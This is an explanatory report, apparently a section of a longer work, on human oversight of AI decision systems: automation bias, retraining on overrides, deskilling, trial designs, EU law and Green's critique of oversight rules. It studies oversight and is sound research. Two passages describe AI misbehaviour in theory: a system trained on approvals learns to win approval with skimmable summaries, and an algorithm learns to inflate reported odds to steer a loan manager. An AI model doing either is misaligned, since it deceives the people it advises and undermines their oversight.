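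The calculation assumes that each new system exactly reproduces the decisions it was trained on, which is unrealistic. If a reviewer corrects an error after a telephone call, the new system may not be able to learn the correction, because the information from the call is not in its data. Wrong overrides that are scattered at random may also not carry over, because a model fitted to thousands of cases does not copy each one. But if most reviewers wrongly refuse people with irregular incomes, the system will learn to do the same. The calculation also assumes that the office keeps receiving similar cases and trains each version only on the latest decisions.

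### When errors become rare

The most doubtful assumption is that c stays constant. As the system improves, reviewers encounter fewer errors, and people tend to miss things they rarely see.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The rarer the cancerous cells were, the more of them the students missed. When one cell in ten was cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because the average student missed a cancerous cell more often than not.

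These students were looking for rare cells rather than rare mistakes by an AI system, so research on automation is closer to the reviewer's task. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an earlier experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer failures than people who did the task manually.

A fall in c alone would raise the final error rate. If the benefits reviewers caught half as many errors but overrode right recommendations as often as before, the final rate would be 11.4%, which is higher than the system's starting rate. If c and w both halved, the final rate would still be 6.1%, but the system would take longer to reach it. The students also raised fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rare, so w might well fall along with c. The rarity of errors therefore doesn't by itself show that retraining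 would make the system worse. It would be more worrying if reviewers became less able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

Epping and colleagues also found a way to reduce the misses. On a commercial platform where people label medical images, 20% of the cells in the real work were cancerous. The researchers varied this share in the test images that gave people feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work when the share in the test images was 50% rather than 20%. A benefits office could try something similar by planting errors more often than they naturally occur, but reviewers might then also override more correct recommendations.

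### Stable points in a packing experiment

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) develops a more general model. It plots the quality of the decisions people make with a system against the quality of the system alone. The next version of the system will be better if people improve on the current one's output, and worse if they degrade it. The process stops at a stable point, where people's decisions are as good as the system's. There can be several such points, some much better than others.

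A company cannot tell from its own records which outcome it is approaching. If it scores each new model by how well it matches staff decisions, a model that copies their mistakes will score well. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts check some of the decisions, or training only on decisions the company has good reason to trust.

Researchers tested part of the theoretical model with 1,408 people who solved packing puzzles. In each puzzle, participants tried to choose the most valuable set from 18 items of different weights and values without exceeding a weight limit. Six AI models suggested solutions worth, on average, between 72% and 92% of the best possible value. People who received the weakest model's suggestions achieved 89.4% of that value, and people who received the strongest model's achieved 92.6%. The second group's improvement over the model's own suggestions was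 not statistically significant, so the researchers estimate that a company retraining on people's answers would settle at about 92%.

The six models were trained on perfect solutions, not on participants' answers, and the researchers linked the results to estimate what a series of retrained models would do. The task was also unusually favourable because the screen displayed the value of both the participant's answer and the model's, whereas a benefits reviewer has no such numbers to compare. Even so, some participants submitted an answer worth less than the model's suggestion.

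### Treating overrides as training data

Simple retraining treats every override as a correction. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose that clinical AI systems should first work out why a clinician disagreed, because different reasons call for different changes:

| Why the clinician overrode | What should change |
|---|---|
| Knew something missing from the record | The information the system collects |
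| Judged the same facts differently | The recommendation |
| Lacked time or staff | Nothing in the system |
| Had to follow a clinic rule | The system's information about local rules |
| Lacked the skill or confidence to act on it | The support the clinician receives |

Singh and colleagues' main example is a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. Suppose the system recommends that family doctors and nurse practitioners prescribe it, but 35 of 50 refer the patient to a cardiologist instead because they are unsure how to start the treatment. A system that learned from the majority would stop recommending the drug. They call this suppression bias.

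Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians whom the system estimates to be more capable in that area of medicine. It bases this estimate partly on how well it can predict their decisions, so a doctor who is right where the system is wrong could look incapable and lose influence where the system most needs correcting. To guard against this, Singh and colleagues would check the trained model against patients' later health. That check is also difficult, because a patient admitted to hospital after an override might have been admitted anyway.

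Singh and colleagues identify another problem that this weighting does not solve. If clinicians habitually refer too few patients to cardiologists, the system will learn to recommend fewer referrals. Once it stops recommending them, clinicians have nothing to override, so the problem does not appear in the log and the override rate looks reassuringly low. They suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the system has learned to suppress, and tracking the ones it no longer makes.

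All of this is a proposal. It grew out of work on a live system, but Singh and colleagues had not yet published any test of its predictions. It also depends on knowing why each clinician disagreed, and the reasons they record are often too poor to show this.

### Repairing hospital alerts

An office can also treat frequent overrides as a sign that something may be wrong, and investigate. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes such an investigation at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. It covered about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff during the first half of 2023, excluding those about drug interactions and allergies. Eleven alerts produced nearly half of all the overrides.

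Staff overrode the most frequent alert, which warned that nobody had verified which medicines a patient was taking at home, 99% of the time. A panel of clinicians and technical staff explained that pharmacists and doctors shared the task of verifying them, and that the alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Since a colleague was already checking the medicines, the doctors were not necessarily ignoring a danger.

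Another alert, which warned that a patient was not under the right infection precautions, suddenly became a problem in April 2023. The technical team found no fault in its logic, but interviews revealed that the hospital had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, which changed the precautions required. The alert had also been intended for infection-control staff, and the nurses who now received it did not think the task was part of their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing it silently to infection-control staff only.

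Nurses kept overriding the alert, and interviews showed that it was going to the wrong people. A system retrained automatically on the override log might have hidden the alert from everyone, including the infection-control staff who wanted it.

The Mayo study measured how often staff overrode each alert, but it gives no figures comparing the periods before and after the repairs. It is good evidence that overrides can help an organisation find a fault, but much weaker evidence that fixing the fault improved anyone's decisions.

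### Loss of skill and attention

The system's effect on reviewers is harder to see in a log. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person to approve some of them. The paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who approve a long series of actions stop paying attention and gradually lose the skills they need to judge those actions.

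Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired reviewers could affect the system. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it reads well. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. The system could become better at getting approval without becoming better at the task. This loop is a hypothesis from a position paper, based on studies of its separate parts.

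*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres began using AI to highlight possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

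The fall of six percentage points is large (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed. The study is an early warning, but a randomised trial that took AI away from some doctors after months of use would be much more convincing.

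Other evidence is self-reported. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who use AI agents, one participant said "my coding skills are getting rusty" from generating everything with AI. Participants checked less when they were short of time and more when the stakes were high, so some of the reduction in checking may be a sensible use of limited attention. However, some participants noticed only later that they had stopped checking carefully.

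Critics object that people will adapt to AI agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and asks them to authorise each one quickly. This distinction is reasonable for agents but applies less well to a benefits reviewer who sees one recommendation at a time.

As remedies, Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and regular work without AI. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with the system less over time. A falling override rate could equally mean that the system has improved, so checking whether reviewers catch planted errors is the better test. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge staff performance.

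### Advice designed for the reviewer's response

Designers may also change a recommendation because they expect people not to follow it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who follows the algorithm with probability θ and otherwise does what they have always done:

actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

For a single decision, this gives the designer no reason to change the advice, because the best option is still the best one to recommend. A sequence of decisions is different. In an invented example, a new drug benefits a patient by 10 points if the doctor lowers the dose a week later and harms the patient by 20 points otherwise. Not starting the drug scores zero. Doctors usually do not lower the dose, and they follow the system's advice 60% of the time.

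value of starting the drug = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

The best plan is to start the drug and then lower the dose, but the system should advise these doctors not to start it. Recommending the drug would be better only if they followed the advice more than two thirds of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, in their model, even rare departures from a plan can make the result far worse than either following it completely or never adopting it.

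They also describe a study that applied the idea in warehouses run by the Chinese retailer Alibaba. An algorithm recommended a box for each order but did not account for items that could be folded or squashed, so workers often chose a smaller box. Sun and colleagues predicted which recommendations workers were more likely than not to reject, and changed them. Workers then rejected 19.3% fewer recommendations, and packing took 4.5% less time. The packing time is the more important result, because a designer can always reduce overrides by recommending whatever people were going to do anyway.

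Designers could exaggerate a recommendation to get the decision they want. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, give the example of a loan manager who is too cautious about good applicants. The manager acts on the square root of the odds the algorithm reports. If the algorithm reports an 80% chance of repayment (odds of 4 to 1), the manager acts as if the chance were 67% (2 to 1). To make the manager act on 80%, the algorithm has to report 94% (16 to 1).

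Xu and Dean show that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm could learn such a response from past decisions, even if its recommendations had been honest until then. But it works less well once the manager realises what is happening and starts to discount the figures. In their model, the algorithm can then convey only a range that contains the right answer, such as "between 70% and 90%", and the manager chooses within it.

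The model is purely theoretical and assumes that the algorithm knows the ideal decision and that the manager has no private information. If the manager had doubts because of something the applicant said, a reported 94% could lead the manager to set aside a good reason for caution. Exaggeration would also make the override log misleading, because it would compare the manager's decisions with figures that were not the system's actual estimates. An office that adjusted its recommendations this way would need to record the original estimates too.

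### Measuring change over repeated use

Short experiments can't detect most of these effects because they observe people before habits have formed. They also usually test one version of the system, so reviewers' decisions can't change it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

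They define four effects, which compare people with different histories at the same point in time. Suppose that after six months an office measured the following accuracy in four groups of reviewers, assigned at random:

| Group | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had the system | 80% |
| Received it for the first time in month six | 86% |
| Had it throughout | 83% |
| Had it for five months, then lost it | 77% |

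The immediate effect is the gain from first receiving the system, here 86 − 80 = 6 percentage points. The habituation effect is the further change from having used it all along, 83 − 86 = −3 points. Their sum is the global effect, the 3 points the office would gain from adopting the system permanently. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have lost the system and people who never had it, 77 − 80 = −3 points, which would be evidence of lost skill. An experiment lasting one afternoon would have measured only the immediate effect.

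Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects. Researchers randomly assign people to have the system throughout, never have it, receive it at staggered dates, or start with it and lose it at staggered dates. At any date after the first, they can compare new users, experienced users, former users and people who have never used it.

Many trials instead randomise each case, so the same person sees some recommendations and not others. The Dane County bail trial did this with a single judge. Any habit the judge formed in cases with a printout could carry over to cases without one. The judge also saw the printout only about half as often as in normal use. Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

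Wang and Baiocchi calculate how far such a trial could miss. In one of their models, reviewers grow more likely to agree with the system the more they use it, whether it is right or wrong. Let p be the share of cases in which they see the recommendation, A the system's accuracy, and h the extra agreement that constant use eventually produces. In a long trial:

error in the estimated effect = −(1 − p) × (2A − 1) × h

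With a system that is 91% accurate, an h of 20 percentage points and reviewers who see half the recommendations, the trial underestimates the system's effect on accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. It misses half of the habit, and the habit improves accuracy in this model because the system is usually right. In a model where reviewers instead tire of wrong alerts and start to ignore the system, the trial overestimates the benefit.

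The stepped design removes this bias but needs many more people because it splits them into so many groups. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing agreement, it estimated the global effect more accurately only with at least 175 decision-makers when the habit was strong, and at least 833 when it was half as strong. A benefits office with ten reviewers could not use it alone, though a national agency might be able to.

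The design also requires the algorithm to stay the same throughout the trial, so it measures only how the system affects reviewers. Wang and Baiocchi leave for future work the case where both the reviewers and the algorithm change. Pedreschi and colleagues call for long-term records of what a system recommended, how people responded, and how the developers then retrained it, which they say existing studies lack.

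An office could start by keeping its original system running in the background after each retraining. Independent experts would decide a random sample of new cases without seeing either version's recommendations, and the office would compare both versions' recommendations with the experts' decisions. It would probably need several hundred cases to detect a fall in errors from 9% to 6%. Repeating the same kind of planted-error test every few months would show whether c and w were also changing.

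## How organisations and laws shape what a reviewer can do

Reviewers may start to miss more planted errors even though neither they nor the software has changed. For example, if an office doubled everyone's caseload, its test results could get worse within a week.

A socio-technical system is a set of people, tools, rules and workload treated as one working unit. The idea comes from a study of British coal mines that Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published in 1951, which examined what happened when pits mechanised. Miners had previously worked in small groups, each of which did the whole job on its own short stretch of coal. Under the new "longwall" method, 40 or more men worked one long coalface over three shifts, and each man did a single task. If one shift fell behind, the next could not do its work properly. The machinery was better, but output was disappointing, and many men suffered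 from stress or stayed away from work.

Trist and Bamforth blamed the way the mines had organised people around the machines. Trist's later research supported this, because teams that shared tasks more flexibly did better on the same kind of coalface. The lesson was to design the work and the tools together.

A benefits office should assess its reviewers together with their interface, caseload, targets, authority, training and appeals process. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors, that rate depends on all of these, and the office should measure it again after changing any of them. The appeals process matters because a successful appeal can alert a reviewer to a mistake, provided someone tells the reviewer the result.

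### A careful reviewer in a hurried office

Suppose a careful reviewer has ten minutes for each file, enough to read all of it. Of 1,000 recommendations, 90 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 60% of those and overrides 1% of the correct ones.

The reviewer then moves to an office with the same software and the same mix of cases. This office allows two minutes per case, and managers count every override against a person's performance rating. The reviewer has time to read only one file in five and approves the rest unread. The 200 files include 18 wrong recommendations. The reviewer spots 11 of them but, to protect their rating, overrides only the 5 they are nearly certain about.

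| | Ten minutes, no penalty | Two minutes, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 54 | 5 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 9 | 1 |
| Override rate | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Final accuracy | 95.5% | 91.4% |

A manager who saw only the second office's log might send the reviewer on a course about automation bias, but the course would not give the reviewer eight more minutes for each file.

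These figures are invented, but research and experience support the same conclusion. Barot's literature review for the French data protection authority, *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (2024), reports that people with very little time to decide follow an algorithm's suggestions closely. Australia's Robodebt scheme, an extreme case of bad targets, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices when the two differed. According to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), many employees who were supposed to check the notices processed them without proper review because management set volume targets.

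Working conditions don't fully explain how well reviewers perform. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city worked in the same court with the same algorithm, yet some were much better than others. An office could separate the effect of working conditions from that of individual differences by randomly giving some reviewers a lighter caseload.

More time would not necessarily make the work bearable either. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that let them choose where to look, such as concentrating on borderline marks or the AI's known weaknesses. Some preferred to focus on answers that were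 easy and enjoyable to mark, which might keep a reviewer motivated but find few errors.

The participants wanted to know exactly what their job was and how the AI reached its marks. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and to talk to other reviewers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with a psychological theory of good work to produce twelve considerations for designing a reviewer's screen. They did not test whether people using a screen designed this way would catch more errors.

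### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively only if four conditions hold. Each suggests records that an office could keep:

| Condition | In a benefits office | Records that could help to show it |
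|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | An override changes what the applicant receives | Overrides that took effect, and how many a manager later reversed |
| Access to relevant facts | The reviewer can see the payslip and knows how the software tends to fail | Documents opened, and planted errors caught |
| Self-control | The reviewer is alert enough to make a decision and act on it | Hours and breaks, and planted errors caught early and late in a shift |
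| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to prevent wrong decisions | Targets and bonus rules, and whether overrides change when these do |

Of the requirements for effective oversight, a reviewer's power to change a decision is the easiest to demonstrate. An override that changed the decision an applicant received is better evidence of that power than a job description, because some offices give reviewers what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which seem to offer influence but make no difference. In some Polish job centres, local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

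Airports already keep good evidence of whether screeners are paying attention and have access to the facts. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed one, so the system tests them and gives them practice at finding something they rarely see.

Intentions are much harder to document, because reviewers don't log motives such as wanting to please a manager. An experiment by the European Commission's research centre, which the EDPS summarises, illustrates the problem. It involved 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was designed to limit discrimination and another wasn't. People were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and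 they tended to put their employer's interests above fairness. Reviewers who act this way may fail to protect applicants even when they have plenty of time and authority.

The four conditions are more useful for working out why oversight fails than for predicting whether it will succeed. In the heart-sound trial, medical staff could listen to every recording and reject the AI's answer. They presumably wanted to be right, yet some gave up correct diagnoses. Perhaps they did not know enough to have "sufficient" access to the facts. But if access counts as sufficient only when people catch the errors, the condition cannot explain why they catch them. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. An office would still have to decide for itself how much is enough, and then test the result.

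Gaube and colleagues give more attention to the organisation in their framework. They separate the task people do with an AI system from overseeing it, and divide that oversight into layers. In a benefits office, a reviewer who reverses one refusal provides real-time oversight. An analyst who notices that most reversed refusals involve irregular incomes, and has the software changed, provides systemic oversight. A compliance officer might find that giving reviewers two minutes per file breaches the office's legal duties, and order it to hire more staff.

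The reviewer in the hurried office had little control over the caseload, but the compliance officer could change it. A framework that spreads oversight across several people therefore fits the socio-technical view better than one based only on the reviewer's effectiveness. However, spreading oversight also gives each person more opportunities to assume that someone else is checking.

### Blame without control

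The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the person closest to the accident absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

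The conditions for effective oversight can help identify when a reviewer is fairly blamed. Sterz and colleagues hold that someone is morally responsible for an outcome if they had the power to affect it, sufficient knowledge, and control over their own actions. Blaming a reviewer who lacked any of these would be unfair, even if that reviewer's name is on the decision.

Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes how the technology companies blamed the investigators. The police chief later said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

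The investigators could have looked harder at the photograph, so they were not simply scapegoats, but they did not choose to give the department a tool that was nearly always wrong. Sterz and colleagues hold that several people can share responsibility. Here, the detective seems responsible for a poor investigation, and the chief and the vendors for making such mistakes likely. The EDPS recommends that after a failure an organisation should examine its procedures, alerts and tools before blaming the person who missed the problem.

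Fear of blame can also affect decisions before anything goes wrong. Staff who expect trouble for a mistaken override but not for a mistaken acceptance have a reason to accept. The Kentucky bail judges may have been in the opposite position, because they could share the blame for a recommended release with the legislature. The same kind of software might protect a judge from blame and expose a caseworker to it, depending on whom their superiors and the public hold responsible.

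### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. This right has exceptions for consent, for contracts that require the processing and for decisions that other laws authorise.

An office could get around this wording by adding a person who approves everything. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. An employee of the lender formally decides whether to grant a loan, so it was unclear whether SCHUFA had made a decision.

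The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score, in the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to paragraph 48 of the judgment, reproduced in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The Court sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

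The judgment gives legal weight to something close to an override rate. But "almost all" refers only to low scores, and a high score might have had much less influence. A high refusal rate also does not prove that lenders deferred to the score, since they might have refused the same people without it. The Court did not have to resolve this because it relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA and the lenders were separate organisations, so it is less certain how the reasoning applies when an office runs its own system and its own staff review the output.

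The AI Act will add more specific duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, which must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control (the European Commission's *Article 14* page).

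The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must give oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk, and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them.

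These rules cover most of the conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues, who point out some gaps. Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, but a reviewer who can't see that an income figure is wrong may have no reason to doubt the recommendation. The law also barely addresses the reviewer's intentions. Being aware of automation bias may not help much, because students in the flight experiments did better after learning about typical errors but not after simply being told to check.

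None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as employment, education and credit, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them:

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
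| In use before those dates | Only after a significant change in its design |
| In use before those dates, and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A public benefits office that bought its software in 2026 and never changed it significantly could wait until August 2030 to comply. A private employer with an equally old hiring system might never have to comply.

Even then, the hurried office might not be breaking the law. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or forbids managers from penalising overrides. A lawyer could argue that a reviewer with two minutes lacks "necessary support", and that one who loses a bonus for disagreeing lacks "authority". But Article 26 also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources, so the answer will depend largely on how regulators and courts interpret those words.

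### What logs can and cannot prove

Deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not expressly require them to record a reviewer's reasons. If reviewers enter their decisions in separate software, the system's log might include its recommendations but not the overrides.

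The UK's data protection regulator, which Green quotes, warns that a decision can still count as solely automated if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it. The EDPS advises organisations to have outside auditors examine how far staff depend on a system. It gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, whose recommendations police followed in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this could reflect well-placed trust, but also raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was.

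The EDPS also suggests that reviewers might have to explain why they reject an output. This would give auditors a written record but, like the Polish rule, would make disagreeing more work than agreeing. Sterz and colleagues add that people who have to file a report after an override may not override if they believe they lack a good explanation. The EDPS's alternative, recording the reviewer's own decision first, avoids this drawback and produces better evidence of independent judgement.

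*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the privacy association IAPP, warns companies that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what should prompt them to intervene and where they can escalate a problem. These records would show that a company had assigned the job properly, but a reviewer with a clear mandate can still approve files without reading them.

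Logs are generally better at disproving careful review than at proving it. If a reviewer approved a refusal without opening the only payslip, the office can hardly claim that they checked the applicant's income, but a reviewer who opened it may still not have read it. One override that took effect shows that staff can override the system, at least sometimes, while a year without any is much harder to interpret.

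A log also cannot show whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. The lender could find out by hiding the score from reviewers in a random sample of applications, as the Dane County trial did with its bail recommendations. No data protection rule described here requires such a test, but it would be far more informative than a year of logged decisions that match the score.

An office that deletes its logs after six months cannot check whether reviewers have become less likely to disagree with the system over several years. Keeping personal data longer has its own risks, so an office might keep monthly totals and delete the details.

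A regulator that treats low override rates as a warning sign could make decisions worse if managers respond by telling staff to disagree with the AI system more often.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green believes the problem goes deeper than badly written rules. He examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven asked for oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches make faulty systems easier to adopt without making them safer:

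1. Governments want to use algorithms that may be inaccurate, biased or too rigid for individual cases.
2. Oversight rules let them do so on the condition that a person can intervene.
3. People cannot reliably correct an algorithm's errors or make up for what it leaves out.
4. Much of the harm therefore remains.
5. The promise of human oversight nevertheless reassures officials, courts and the public, and shifts blame to front-line staff.
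6. Therefore, the rules legitimise faulty algorithms without correcting them.

The third premise has considerable support. Green cites research on automation bias, explanations that increased trust in wrong advice, and judges who overrode recommendations for release. The later bail study, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm, also supports it. But unreliable reviewers can still do some good. Those in the invented benefits office missed most of the system's errors, yet they corrected more than they introduced. The child-protection trial, in which teams with a risk score reduced injuries, also suggests that people and algorithms can work well together under the right conditions.

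Green supports the fifth premise with good examples of officials using human review as reassurance. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as precise and objective, then called it just a "second opinion" when critics objected. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

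Green considers this reasoning circular because there is no point in using a score that is not allowed to change any sentence. His criticism is strong against a general rule, but the court could answer that a score may influence some sentences without having changed this one. The case does support his broader point that the court relied on judges' discretion to deal with a tool it doubted.

The examples show that officials mention human oversight when they defend an algorithm, but not that they would have abandoned the algorithm without an oversight rule. Some might have used it with no reviewer. Researchers could compare similar agencies in places that introduced such rules at different times, counting both the algorithms they adopted and the errors that reached the public.

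### Green's alternative and the replies to it

Green does not propose removing people and letting algorithms decide. He wants agencies to justify each system before they use it. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned outright. For the rest, the role of the algorithm would depend on how far the agency can trust it and how much individual judgement the decision needs:

| | Little need for judgement | Great need for judgement |
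|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that planned to combine an algorithm with human oversight would have to test them together, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. It would assume that oversight does not work until the tests showed otherwise. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for this is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

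Sterz and colleagues reply that critics should not dismiss human oversight before anyone has defined what makes it effective. They read the evidence as mixed and point to cases of people catching automated errors. Results from rushed or untrained reviewers may not apply to reviewers who have time, information and authority. Green accepts that better design could help but doubts it would be enough, because training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He also argues that even perfect oversight would not justify a system that is unjust when it works correctly, such as one that expands surveillance.

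The AI Act partly counters the claim that lawmakers use oversight as a substitute for good systems. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that persist "despite the application of other requirements", so a provider could not defend an inaccurate system simply by adding a reviewer. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires test results showing that the assigned reviewers catch errors, which is the evidence Green most wants.

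A harder objection is that people make bad decisions without algorithms too. If an agency must prove that a new system works before using it, but never has to prove the same about its existing staff, it may keep a worse process for years. Bail decisions in the mid-Atlantic city could have been an example. Green notes that an agency that rejects an algorithm doesn't have to leave everything else unchanged, but in practice it might. His tests would be fairer if they also measured how staff perform alone.

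His own proposal could also legitimise bad systems. A council might approve a long technical report that few of its members understood, and the agency could then point to the vote when something went wrong. Johann Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", which the EDPS recommends considering, would provide some protection. Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be biased or careless, so he proposes rotating them, involving several people in decisions, publishing test results and letting those affected go to court. An agency could also set a limit in advance, for example by promising to suspend the software if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors. A council could enforce that promise without understanding how the software works.
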